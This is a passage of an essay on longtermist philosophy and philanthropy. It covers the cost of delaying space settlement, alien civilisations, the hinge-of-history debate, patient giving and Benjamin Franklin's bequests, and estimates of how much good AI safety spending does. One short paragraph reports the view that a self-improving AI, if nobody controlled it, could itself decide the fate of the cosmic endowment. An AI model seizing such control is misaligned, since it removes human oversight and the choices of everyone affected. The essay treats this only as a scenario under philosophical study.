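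The edge moves inwards by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the distance, so the yearly loss is roughly three parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year.

Each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the accessible volume. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, argues that the proportion should guide us rather than the number of galaxies, and rejects "a grand strategy of haste". A year's wait is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success, or the quality of what people do in each galaxy, by more than one part in 5 billion. On this estimate, losing 1% of the volume takes 50 million years, so a percentage point of safety justifies five times as much delay as in the billion-year example. A ten-year pause in building some dangerous technology would put about 30 galaxies out of reach, but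 would be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by more than 0.0000002 percentage points.

Very long delays, however, would put many galaxies out of reach. Ord estimates that we would lose access to about 20% of the galaxies by waiting a billion years, and about 80% by waiting 10 billion. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain within reach, because gravity holds them together.

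Ord points out that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their whole lives, whereas matter falling towards a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. A civilisation that learned to use black holes this way would therefore lose little if some starlight went to waste before it arrived. Computers can also, in theory, do far more with the same energy when their surroundings are colder, and the universe is cooling, so waiting 500 billion years might allow a trillion times as much computation. Other physicists have questioned that strategy, and it may be impossible to build a computer that works at such temperatures. If the strategy does work, the best use of much of the endowment lies far in the future, and an early start matters mainly for securing the material.

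All this assumes that the expansion keeps accelerating, since the reachable universe has an edge only if it does (*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, 2025). If the acceleration eventually stopped, travellers could in principle reach any galaxy, and a late start would put none of them permanently out of reach. If dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, grew stronger, it could tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms. Ord notes that a civilisation in such a universe might have to be much less patient. When he wrote, measurements fitted constant dark energy to within about 10% but did not rule out the alternatives.

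### If other civilisations are already expanding

Armstrong and Sandberg meant their plan as evidence about aliens. If humans could spread to other galaxies, so could other civilisations, and many had a head start. A civilisation that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from any of about 2.6 million galaxies. None seems to have come, and the obvious conclusion is that such civilisations are very rare. This supports Bostrom's assumption that the space is unoccupied.

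In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) interpret the absence of visible aliens differently. They start with the puzzle that humans have appeared surprisingly early. If life must pass about six very unlikely steps to produce a civilisation, its chance of passing all six grows with the sixth power of the time available. A planet that lasts twice as long therefore has 64 times the chance. Small stars can burn for trillions of years, so most civilisations should arise long after ours.

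Their explanation is that some civilisations expand quickly, change every region they enter, and leave no room there for new ones to evolve, which sets a deadline. Any civilisation that still finds the sky empty must therefore have appeared early. We do not see the expanding civilisations because they travel nearly as fast as their light, so they would already have reached most places from which their territory would be visible. On this model, they already control 40–50% of the universe. Our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

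Even the largest of these shares is hundreds of times smaller than Ord's 20 billion galaxies, but this weakens Bostrom's argument less than the size of the reduction suggests. Hanson and colleagues assume that an average galaxy has about 10⁸ stars. A share of 100,000 galaxies would then contain 10¹³ stars, the number Bostrom started with.

Rivals would increase the loss from delay. If they surround us and expand as fast as we do, each year we delay moves the border where we meet them inwards by half a year's travel. If we would meet them in 2 billion years, each year of delay loses us, by a rough calculation, about one part in 1.3 billion of our final volume. If we would meet them in 200 million years, the loss is one part in 130 million, nearly forty times Ord's figure. Even then, one percentage point of safety would make up for a delay of between 1.3 million and 13 million years, so rivals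 would have to be far closer to justify rushing.

Alien civilisations would also change how much is lost if humans go extinct. Bostrom counts every star that humans fail to settle as wasted. If aliens would settle those stars later and live well there, the loss is only the difference between their use of the stars and ours, plus the time the stars stood empty. If the aliens' lives would be miserable, or if they have no experiences at all, the loss is as large as Bostrom thought. Hanson's model covers how fast aliens expand but not how they live.

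In *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, Barta (2023) argues against the model based on what observers like us should expect to find. The model also relies heavily on one example, the history of life on Earth, and nobody can count the unlikely steps in that history with much confidence.

Competition could begin among humans. Armstrong's advice to wait assumes a civilisation that acts as one, and readers of his post objected that a less patient group may take the surrounding stars while others wait. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) finds that when two groups from the same species race openly, the one with more resources shuts the other out completely. He also finds that settling nearby space slowly and using its resources to launch faster ships works well. A group that fears being shut out has a reason to hurry even if humanity as a whole would do better to wait, so patience on Ord's scale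 would require an agreement that people keep.

Bostrom's later *AI creation and the cosmic host* discusses powerful beings that may already exist elsewhere. According to *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), he argues that we may have reasons to follow their norms, and that they might prefer us to build superintelligence. Nobody knows whether such beings exist or what they want. Such a preference would count against never building superintelligence, but it would give little reason to build it this decade instead of next century.

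### When an empty universe is no loss

Another reader of Armstrong's post raised a more basic objection, asking whether anyone had shown that we value these future lives in proportion to their number. Many people would say we don't. An uninhabited planet has no one to feel deprived, and it seems odd to call its sunshine wasted.

On a person-affecting view this settles the matter, and neither the 10³⁸ nor the 10²³ counts.

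Some people see nothing wrong with an empty galaxy but still care whether humanity continues. They may want there to be scientists, musicians and families in a million years without wanting as many of them as possible. For them, a delay in settling space matters very little unless it makes humanity more fragile, while extinction would end everything they hoped for. They have even more reason than Bostrom to put safety first, though not to pursue it at the expense of everything else.

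The same pattern appears if value has an upper limit. Suppose the value of history is N ÷ (N + 10¹⁴), where N is the number of good lives ever lived, so that value approaches 1 as N grows but never reaches it. The hundred billion or so lives so far give a value of about 0.001. Newberry's 100 trillion lives on Earth would raise it to about 0.5, and a settled Solar System would bring it so close to 1 that the other galaxies could add practically nothing. A civilisation with this view would lose almost no value by waiting a billion years to leave the Solar System, provided that it survived.

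But Bostrom's claim that even the slightest effect on the chance of settlement outweighs everything else no longer holds. If value adds up without limit and 10³⁵ lives are possible, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10²⁹ lives. With the ceiling, it is worth at most about 100 million lives at their present value. That is still a great deal, but we can compare it with what the same effort would achieve against disease or war.

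The figure of 10¹⁴ was arbitrary, and the result depends on it. If we replace it with a billion, the people who have already lived account for 99% of all possible value, so extinction tomorrow would prevent at most the remaining 1%.

A ceiling might also apply to the whole universe, not just to human history. If there is enough happy life elsewhere, the total may already be close to that ceiling whatever we do. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) reports a lower bound for the size of the universe of about 7.7 times the part we can observe, and finds no cosmologist who has proposed an upper bound. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin argue that the universe probably contains infinitely many civilisations exactly like ours.

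If the universe contains infinitely many good lives, adding 10³⁸ more does not increase the total, which is a problem even for someone who thinks that value adds up without limit. Bostrom sets this possibility aside in his paper. Such a person could reply by comparing only the parts of the universe that our choice affects, where 10³⁸ extra lives are more than none. Someone who thinks total value has an upper limit cannot use this reply, because on her view the value of a life here depends on how many good lives there are everywhere else.

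## 2011–2021: whether later generations can do more good than we can

A fund that survives for centuries may still miss the time when its money could have done the most good. Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history." He thought if people acted wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. A dollar spent during such a period might do more good than thousands spent afterwards.

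Parfit made the claim in passing and hardly argued for it. MacAskill describes two views of history that could support it, then argues that the claim is probably false.

### Time of perils and lock-in

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", a limited period of unusually high extinction risk. On this view, humanity's began with nuclear weapons, and engineered diseases will make it worse. It will end when people learn to control such technologies or settle enough planets that no single disaster can kill everyone.

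The later fall in risk matters as much as the present danger. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% this century. If it stays at 10% in every later century, humanity can expect to last about ten centuries, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds only about ten years on average. If the risk instead drops almost to zero after this century and humanity then lasts a million centuries, the same cut adds a million years on average. A donor must also be able to reduce the risk, or it gives her no reason to spend now.

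The other view is that advanced AI will soon cause a lock-in. MacAskill associates it mainly with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. An AI that can improve its own intelligence would become better at making further improvements, and within days or weeks it might be more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Whoever controlled it, or the AI itself if nobody did, could then decide what happens to the cosmic endowment. Almost all the influence anyone ever has over the future would fall within a few decades.

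Parfit, though, spoke of the next few centuries, which leaves plenty of time to invest. The economist Philip Trammell makes this point in Wiblin, Lempel and Harris's interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…* (2020). If influence stayed high for 400 years, he would still invest now and spend in about year 350.

MacAskill therefore tests the bolder claim that people alive now are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. He defines influentialness as the expected good from spending a dollar at a given time, which depends on people's knowledge as well as their circumstances. A hunter-gatherer may once have had a chance to change the entire human future, but if she could not have known about it, she was not influential in this sense.

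### What waiting is worth

Trammell built a mathematical model of the choice between spending and waiting in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020). A simple version compares a dollar spent today with a dollar invested and spent later:

gain from waiting = growth of the money × (influentialness then ÷ influentialness now) × chance that the fund and its purpose survive

If the answer is greater than 1, the donor should wait. At 5% a year, a fund grows 17,000-fold over 200 years. If there is a 1% chance each year that a war, a hostile government or a disloyal trustee ends the fund or its purpose, it has a 13% chance of lasting 200 years, which reduces the expected growth to about 2,300-fold. Waiting is still better unless a dollar does 2,300 times as much good today as it would then. But a yearly chance of failure of nearly 5% would cancel the expected growth.

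Sometimes a donor's share of the world's wealth matters more than the amount she has. In a political campaign, ten times as much money is no help if the other side also has ten times as much. A fund that beats world growth by one percentage point a year increases its share sevenfold, but only if it survives. The same 1% yearly chance of failure reduces the expected factor from 7 to 0.98, so she gains nothing by waiting.

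Returns also diminish as donors use up the best opportunities. If the good done rises with the square root of the amount spent, 17,000 times as much money does only about 130 times as much good. This matters less to a donor who supplies a small part of a cause's funding, because her spending barely changes which opportunities are left.

Differences in knowledge affect the middle term of the formula. In MacAskill's grant example, a later person with an 80% chance of success is a third more influential than a donor with a 60% chance. If the money doesn't grow, a 25% chance of losing it before it reaches the later person would cancel that advantage. The same method works when the opportunities may change. Suppose the donor's best option is worth 1 unit, and a later person's best option is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5. The average is 1.25, so the donor should pass the money on. If the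 chance of the better option is only 10%, the average is 0.65 and she should spend the money herself.

Trammell attributes much of the return on investment to impatience. In the Ramsey rule, the return compensates investors partly because extra money will be worth less to them when they are richer, and partly for pure time preference. Most people care less about their own later years, and less still about their descendants, so they invest only if the return makes up for the delay. A donor who cares equally about people at all dates collects the extra return without losing anything she values. If impatience adds two percentage points to the return and her fund has a 0.5% yearly chance of failure, the remaining 1.5 points multiply the good she can do by about 20 over 200 years.

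By Trammell's figures in Wiblin and colleagues, for example, a 100-year lease on land costs about 90% as much as the land itself. Someone who buys the land and sells the lease therefore pays only about a tenth of the land's price for the right to use it forever once the lease ends.

Trammell also worked out an example in which waiting does more good even though the money eventually goes to rich people. A donor invests a dollar for 279 years at 4.4% and gives the resulting $165,000 to ordinary investors in rich countries, who by then are 250 times as rich as such investors are today. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to wealth, the gift does about 660 times as much good as giving the dollar to such an investor now. Trammell calculates that this is just enough to beat giving the dollar to one of the world's poorest people now. He doesn't recommend the plan, and the result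 fails if money eventually stops making people happier. But the example shows that ending poverty would not by itself remove the case for waiting.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that poor people could invest the money themselves. If a donor gives them $10 billion today, they can put it in an index fund and earn the same return she would have earned. If they prefer to buy food or repair a roof, it seems presumptuous to keep the money from them because it would grow. Trammell's point about descendants is a partial answer, because the people who would benefit in 200 years have no say in how today's recipients spend the money. But a hungry person who spends it at once may do so because she needs it more than her richer descendants will, rather than because she is impatient.

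Uncertainty about investment returns can strengthen the case for waiting. Over a century, a certain annual return of 5% multiplies a fund by 131. An even chance of a 10% or 0% annual return multiplies it by about 6,900 on average, because the fund grows nearly 14,000-fold if it earns 10%. Most of the expected value comes from the luckiest outcomes, so this advantage can disappear if spending has sharply diminishing returns. If each tenfold increase in spending adds the same amount of good, the gamble is slightly worse than the certain 5%.

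### The base-rate argument

If waiting can do thousands of times as much good as spending now, a donor who spends now needs a very good reason to think the present is special. MacAskill argues from base rates that such reasons are hard to find.

MacAskill thinks that, before looking at any evidence, each of us should reason as if we were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, which is Newberry's estimate for a humanity that stays on Earth, the chance of being among the million most influential people is one in 100 million.

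Evidence could raise that figure. Its strength is measured by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this factor gives the new odds. Moving from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a factor of about 10 million. A clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance gives a factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology could be millions of times as strong as a good trial.

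MacAskill thinks we should be suspicious if our reasoning puts us at the most important time in history, just as we would suspect that a pack of cards dealt in perfect order had not been shuffled. Improbability alone doesn't justify this suspicion, since any particular order of a shuffled pack has a probability of about one in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe what we see when someone deals the cards. Our reasoning could mislead us because present dangers are easier to see than future ones, and because people who want more done about extinction may exaggerate the risk without meaning to. Such claims about one's own time are also old. More than 2,000 years ago, the philosopher Li Si told the ruler of Qin that his chance to unify China was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

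An earlier version of the argument, MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), put the chance that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called made-up and unstable. In an early reply to the post, Ord objected that MacAskill should not have started by treating all periods as equally likely to be the most influential. Ord argued that human extinction and permanent lock-in can happen only once, and an early one prevents any later one, so the critical event is more likely to come early.

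Ord used a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace: if something of unknown probability has not happened in *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(*n* + 2). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives this century a chance of about one in 2,000. Counting lives instead of years raises the chance to about 5%, because roughly a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. Another common version of the rule halves it to 2.5%.

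MacAskill answered that this rule would give the first human a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. Ord replied that he would use the rule mainly where one event rules out later ones, which is true of extinction and lock-in but not of strength. This restriction seems fair. He also objected that MacAskill's method implausibly leaves almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century, even after we consider the evidence.

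But Ord's 5% is the chance that a critical event occurs, and a donor also needs to be able to influence it. If a lock-in is coming this century but nobody yet understands how to improve it, her money may do more good spent later by people who know more.

### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen (2023), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, argues that neither MacAskill's base-rate argument nor his argument from past trends should persuade us. One objection is that MacAskill has changed the claim by adding a prediction that an astronomical number of people will live. The usual version doesn't include that prediction, so it allows that this century could be decisive because humanity ends in it.

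Leaving out the prediction changes the arithmetic considerably. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a hundred trillion people will live and a 1% chance that humanity ends soon, after 120 billion lives. If every life has an equal chance of belonging to the most influential generation, the 8 billion people alive now have about a one-in-12,500 chance of being that generation if the future is long, and a one-in-15 chance if it is short. The weighted average is about one in 1,300, so a 1% chance of early extinction makes the hinge claim almost ten times as likely as it would be if a long future were certain.

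MacAskill can answer that most people who believe we live at the hinge of history also think humanity has a reasonable chance of surviving it. This commits them to his bolder version of the claim, in which a few people near the beginning of a vast history have unusual influence over all of it. But Mogensen's objection still shows that we can't infer from the possibility of an enormous future that our influence is probably small without asking how likely a short future is.

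His other objection is that MacAskill's definition of influentialness is too ambiguous to support the argument from past trends. Mogensen thinks the argument works only on a reading of the definition that doesn't suit the practical question of when to spend. It is unclear, for example, whose influence we should compare. A typical landowner in 1600 might have wasted a large gift, while someone with our concerns but only the knowledge of that time might have used it well. It is also unclear what would count as the same gift in both periods. In 2019, MacAskill suggested a fixed amount of usable energy, in the form of grain in the past, oil today and perhaps antimatter in the future. But a sack of grain may once have given someone much more power in a village than the same energy in oil gives a buyer now.

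### Why a donor in 1600 should have waited

MacAskill's argument from past trends is easier to accept than his argument from base rates, because it doesn't require a guess about how many people will ever live. He asks us to imagine a well-educated European in 1600 who wants to do as much good as possible. She would not have known about most of the natural threats to humanity, and could not have done anything about an asteroid or a supervolcano. Educated people of her time believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They also accepted slavery and the torture of heretics. If she had spent a fortune on what she thought best, she might have done harm, so we would rather she had passed the money on to us.

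The same seems true, to a lesser degree, of a donor in 1920 or 1970. Scientists first described nuclear winter in the 1980s, and philosophers began to study population ethics seriously only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. If we know more than people did in 1970, people in 2070 will probably know more than we do, and they may have found serious mistakes in what we now consider good causes. So we should treat them as we wish the donor in 1600 had treated us.

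Lempel questions this in the interview with Trammell, suggesting that a thoughtful donor in the 1950s or 1960s might have worked on preventing nuclear war or eradicating smallpox, both of which still look like excellent choices. MacAskill agrees that smallpox eradication did enormous good, but doubts that donors could have picked it out in advance from the many aid projects that failed.

Growing knowledge also helps a donor only if later people use it for ends she would endorse. A Victorian who left money to the twenty-first century might be appalled by what we did with it. MacAskill acknowledges in his 2019 post that if values change without improving, she had a reason to spend the money herself. But he thinks later people are likely to understand morality better, just as they understand science better. On that assumption, she should have let us decide how to use the money, even if we went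 against her values.

Someone also has to pay for the research that later generations would learn from. If every donor since 1600 had waited for better science, science would have advanced less. That favours spending some money now on research, which MacAskill suggests may be unusually valuable if his argument is right.

A more serious weakness is that we cannot predict from a steady trend when it will end. If a lock-in happens in 2050, influentialness may rise every year until then and collapse the year after. A donor in 2049 who relied on the trend would pass her money on to people who could no longer use it to influence the long-run future.

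### Only the times that money can reach

Greg Lewis, commenting on the 2019 post, pointed out that a donor can ignore most of history. She can't send money to the past, and she can hardly count on a fund lasting a million years. She only needs to know how influential the present is compared with the times her money could reach, perhaps within the next thousand years.

This greatly weakens the base-rate argument. Trammell suggests that someone who wants to spend now has to show only that this is the most important century of the next ten. If all ten start out equally likely, the chance is one in ten, and raising it to a half takes a Bayes factor of 9, which does not require extraordinary evidence.

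MacAskill finds the narrower claim much more plausible but thinks it lacks good evidence. The best argument that our time is unusual rests on rapid economic growth. If the world economy grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so the period of fast growth must be brief. Dangerous inventions are more likely to arrive during that period because people are inventing things faster. MacAskill says that anyone who gives this idea even a 10% chance of being right should think there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years.

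He draws a similar conclusion from everyone still living on one planet. Today's economy is tiny compared with that of a civilisation spread across the galaxy, so each dollar is a larger share of the total, and ideas can reach almost everyone at once. But all of this may be just as true in 2200. MacAskill concluded that the most influential people had probably not been born yet, a judgement he later revised as AI progress sped up.

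Knowing which century is critical might not be enough to tell a donor when to spend. If the critical year is 2057, a donor in 2020 should save for 37 years, and a 5% return would multiply her money by about six in that time. To justify spending at once, she has to think that the next few years matter more than the rest of the century by a larger factor than her fund is likely to grow by.

A donor's expectations about extinction may also affect the return she can get. Trammell observes that if everyone knows there is a 1% yearly risk of extinction, investors should demand a return about one percentage point higher to wait, which offsets the donor's reason to hurry. This offset depends on investors seeing the danger and being able to respond to it. He suspects that most people did not know how serious the risk was during the Cuban missile crisis, and that money could have done little to reduce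 it.

### Benjamin Franklin's 200-year experiment

All these calculations assume that a fund can earn a good return for centuries while its managers respect its purpose. Benjamin Franklin tried this, with the same 5% return and 200-year period as MacAskill's example.

In *Codicil to his Will* (1789), Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5% to young married craftsmen who had finished an apprenticeship. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after 100 years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works such as bridges and water pipes, and lend out the rest for another century, by which time it would have grown to £4,061,000. He divided the final sum between the cities and their states but did not say how to use it. He worried that it was "a vain fancy" to expect the plan to continue without interruption.

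Both funds survived but held far less than Franklin had hoped. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) gives their combined value in 1991 as $6.5 million, against his forecast of $36 million. *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* (Butterfield, 1990) reports that Boston had $4.5 million and Philadelphia $2 million, a difference the historian Whitfield Bell attributed to wiser investment in Boston. Over such a long time, a yearly return about 0.9 percentage points below Franklin's 5% is enough to explain the entire shortfall.

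Inflation makes the result look worse. Bell guessed that the original £2,000 might have bought as much in 1790 as $1 million did in 1990. If so, the money left at the end could buy only about six or seven times as much as Franklin's gift. That is a real return of about 1% a year, not counting what the cities withdrew at the halfway point. MacAskill's factor of 17,000 assumes a 5% annual return after inflation and no withdrawals.

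The managers caused much of the trouble. Yenawine finds that those in both cities failed to keep lending to craftsmen, though the loans were supposed to do good throughout the 200 years. According to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, a failed lawsuit by Franklin's heirs in 1891 delayed the first payout in Boston. In 1894 the managers there handed over $329,300 for a technical school, but the state's highest court later ruled that the city aldermen among them had no authority over the fund. The school did not open until 1908.

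When the 200 years were up, people argued again about how to use the money. Philadelphia's mayor dropped a plan for an Aretha Franklin concert after public criticism, and a committee he appointed proposed using the city's share to help school leavers learn a trade, which was close to what Benjamin Franklin had wanted. Massachusetts officials had to consider whether the state's share would be absorbed by its budget deficit. The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story* says the Philadelphia science museum received $850,000 and put it towards a building campaign that included an IMAX theatre.

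It is hard to judge whether Franklin did more good by waiting. In 1790, the money could have helped a few dozen craftsmen at once, since he capped each loan at £60. Over two centuries it funded many such loans and helped to pay for a technical school, a museum and training grants. This is a respectable record, but far short of the thousandfold gains in the calculations. It may also make patient giving in general look better than it is, since people remember Franklin's funds partly because they lasted. Trammell notes the same problem with historical stock returns, which look better if we leave out countries such as Russia, where investors lost everything.

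### Why patient donors wait while others spend

Even if humanity as a whole should spend some money now and some later, it doesn't follow that each donor should. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studies donors who support the same cause but differ in how much they care about its future. In the simplest cases, the patient donors spend nothing at first and the impatient ones spend nothing later.

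Suppose two donors each have $100 million for research on the same disease, and both earn 5% a year on unspent money. The impatient donor gives $10 million a year, so her money lasts about 14 years. If the patient donor also gives $10 million a year from the start, the researchers get $20 million a year for 14 years and then nothing. If he waits, they get $10 million a year from her, and by the time her money runs out, his fund has doubled to $200 million, enough to provide $10 million a year indefinitely from its returns.

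By waiting, the patient donor keeps funding steady, as he wants, but the impatient donor can take advantage of this. Once she knows he will fund the later years, she can give $20 million a year until her money runs out in about six years, leaving him to pay for everything afterwards. Trammell calls this the impatient donor's "first-mover advantage". Patience is still worth a lot to a small donor. As a patient donor's share of the original money shrinks towards zero, the good he does by following his own schedule, relative to spending at a less patient donor's rate, typically grows without limit.

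This reasoning works only if impatient donors are already paying for the same thing. If nobody else funds research on a neglected danger, a patient donor who waits leaves that research unfunded during the years when it may matter most. Early research can also earn a return, since one discovery may lead to others. If knowledge about the disease grows faster than 5% a year, funding research now is a better investment than waiting.

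American law requires charitable foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, which limits how much a patient donor can save for later. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (2020) gives a formula, which goes back to Ramsey and Trammell, for the best share to spend each year. If doubling the spending always adds the same amount of good, that share equals the donor's discount rate. For a donor without pure time preference, the discount rate is the yearly chance that the money will become useless, whether through theft, betrayal or the end of humanity. If that chance is 0.5%, the donor should spend 0.5% of the fund a year and let the rest grow. But if the fund earns 5% a year, the compulsory payout would use up the entire return, and the fund would never grow.

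A donor who expects a 5% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe or an irreversible lock-in should, for that reason alone, spend 5% of their fund each year. Anyone deciding in 2026 how fast to give away an AI fortune therefore has to estimate that chance.

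## 2019–2026: strong longtermism and the objections from uncertainty

A donor who decides to spend now still has to choose a cause. In a paper that first circulated in 2019, Greaves and MacAskill imagine a philanthropist called Shivani deciding how to give away, say, $10,000. She could protect people from malaria or fund work that makes a catastrophe such as human extinction slightly less likely. They argue that the work on catastrophes does far more good in expectation, and that governments setting budgets and graduates choosing careers face much the same choice.

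They use such cases to defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. The far future here means everything more than about a century away. They claim that some other options do many times more good than malaria charities, not that those charities do little.

### What $10,000 can buy

Their benchmark is insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria. Using 2020 figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, they estimate that the nets save a life for about $4,000, so $10,000 saves 2.5 lives. They treat this as roughly the most a donor can do for people in the near future, though they allow that a more speculative project might do better.

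Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of some gifts fade to nothing over the centuries. But a gift can have lasting effects if it reduces the chance of extinction, which is permanent, or of a lock-in under an AI or a dictator, which might last as long as civilisation does.

To estimate what her money achieves, Shivani needs to know how much it reduces the risk and how many lives depend on the result. Greaves and MacAskill admit there is no hard evidence for AI. In a survey they cite, 352 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of existential catastrophe. They assume a much lower risk of 0.1% over the next century, and suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. That spending would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If a smaller gift has a proportional effect, Shivani's $10,000 lowers it by one in ten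 billion.

They make similar estimates for pandemics and asteroids. Spending $250 billion on health systems might remove 1% of the risk that a pandemic causes extinction this century, which they put at about one in 22,000. Finding almost every remaining asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide would cost at most another $1.2 billion, but the chance that one hits the Earth in the next hundred years is only about one in 150 million.

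They use three figures for the number of lives at stake. The lowest, 10¹⁴, is Newberry's estimate for a humanity that never leaves Earth. The middle one, 10¹⁸, is the expected number of lives from a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the Solar System. The highest is 10²⁴, and they think any reasonable estimate is at least that large. The table shows the expected number of lives that $10,000 saves or makes possible.

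| Use of $10,000 | If 10¹⁴ lives are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Finding large asteroids | 0.003 | 30 | 30 million |
| Preventing pandemics | 2 | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| Making AI safer | 10,000 | 100 million | 100 trillion |

With the lowest figure, only the work on AI is estimated to do more good than the bed nets. A cautious reader who expects humanity to stay on Earth therefore has to rely on the AI estimate, which has the least evidence behind it.

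That estimate also assumes few others are paying for such work. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, the only major foundation that focused on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it. They aren't sure their conclusion would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. The world spends far less than that, but Anthropic's founders alone have pledged several thousand times that foundation's yearly spending on AI risk. If even a small part of such fortunes went to AI safety, Shivani's next $10,000 would probably achieve less.

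The AI case has one advantage over the others. On a person-affecting view, it may be no loss if future people never exist. But if an AI or a dictator takes permanent control, a large population may exist anyway, and the donor's gift affects how well those people live. On most views of population ethics, that matters. On the strictest person-affecting views it does not, because different people would exist depending on the outcome.

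### Telling good effects from bad ones

Suppose Shivani goes shopping and delays a stranger on the way home. He and his partner then conceive at a slightly different moment, so a different child is born, whose descendants may include a tyrant or a great doctor. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are clueless about such effects, and that this undermines any attempt to guide our acts by their overall consequences.

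The usual reply is that these possibilities cancel out. Shivani has no more reason to expect a tyrant if she goes shopping than if she stays at home, so neither possibility changes the expected value of the trip.

A grant for AI research is harder to assess, because there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. The grant might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make AI more reliable and therefore more profitable, so that companies build dangerous systems sooner. These effects don't obviously cancel out, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves and MacAskill answer that it would be too pessimistic to think safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

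Shivani may also be overlooking something important, like MacAskill's donor in 1600. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a medieval donor who might have tried to help the far future by spreading Christianity by force, without imagining what science could do. They reply that a donor can only use what she knows, and that she can include "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of" in her calculation. This is a good defence of acting on one's best guess, but it also applies to the medieval donor, who was acting on his.

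If Shivani doubts her judgement that much, she can pay for research into what would help, or save the money for people who know more. Greaves and MacAskill count both as ways to benefit the far future. To defeat their argument, a critic must therefore show that these options would fail too.

Other philosophers object to giving such uncertain events a single probability. They think Shivani should consider a range of probabilities and call one option better only if it does better under every probability in the range. Suppose she thinks her gift might lower the risk of catastrophe by one in 10 billion or raise it by one in 20 billion. With 10¹⁴ lives to come, its expected effect is anywhere between 10,000 lives gained and 5,000 lost, so she can't rank it against the nets.

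Greaves and MacAskill don't think a reasonable range extends that far. They calculate that AI safety work would save fewer lives than bednets if there were only 10¹⁴ future people, the chance of catastrophe were 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk. They find this combination unreasonable, though they are less confident in excluding it from a reasonable range than in rejecting it as a single best estimate. Much therefore depends on whether a sensible person could believe that safety work does harm on balance.

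Even if she could, it wouldn't follow that Shivani should buy nets. The table's figure of 2.5 lives leaves out the later effects of those people surviving, such as changes in population and economic growth. Shivani may be just as clueless about these effects. To prefer the nets, she needs a reason to ignore distant effects she can't assess, and that reason would let her ignore them for both options.

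One version of the worry is psychological. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, and Shivani may prefer the nets for the same reason. Greaves and MacAskill think this preference is irrational. They add that someone who cares about others should worry about uncertainty in the world's fate rather than in her own contribution to it. Humanity's chance of survival is already very uncertain, and paying for pandemic preparations need not make it more so.

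### How long the effect lasts

Even if safety work reduces the risk, its effect may not last. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) considers later events that would cancel it. If Shivani's money helps humanity survive this century, a different disaster may destroy it later. If humanity dies out, another intelligent species may eventually evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and take its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether her gift succeeded.

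Small yearly chances of such events add up. At 0.1% a year, an effect has about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. Tarsney builds this into a formula:

expected gain = change in the chance of survival × the sum, over all future years, of (value of survival in year t × e^(−rt))

Here r is the yearly rate of cancelling events, and e^(−rt) is the chance that none has happened by year t. This factor reduces the weight of later years as a discount rate would, although Tarsney cares equally about people at all dates.

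He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. For work on existential risk, he deliberately assumes a small effect, supposing that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, its chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point. At that rate, the labour $1 million could buy would raise the chance by one in 50 trillion.

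If humanity stays on Earth and lives six billion healthy years each year, as Tarsney estimates it does now, each year that the effect lasts is worth only 0.00012 healthy years in expectation. To match the health programmes, the effect would have to last about 83 million years on average, so the rate of cancelling events would have to be below about 0.000000012 a year. Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding. The chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might exceed it on its own.

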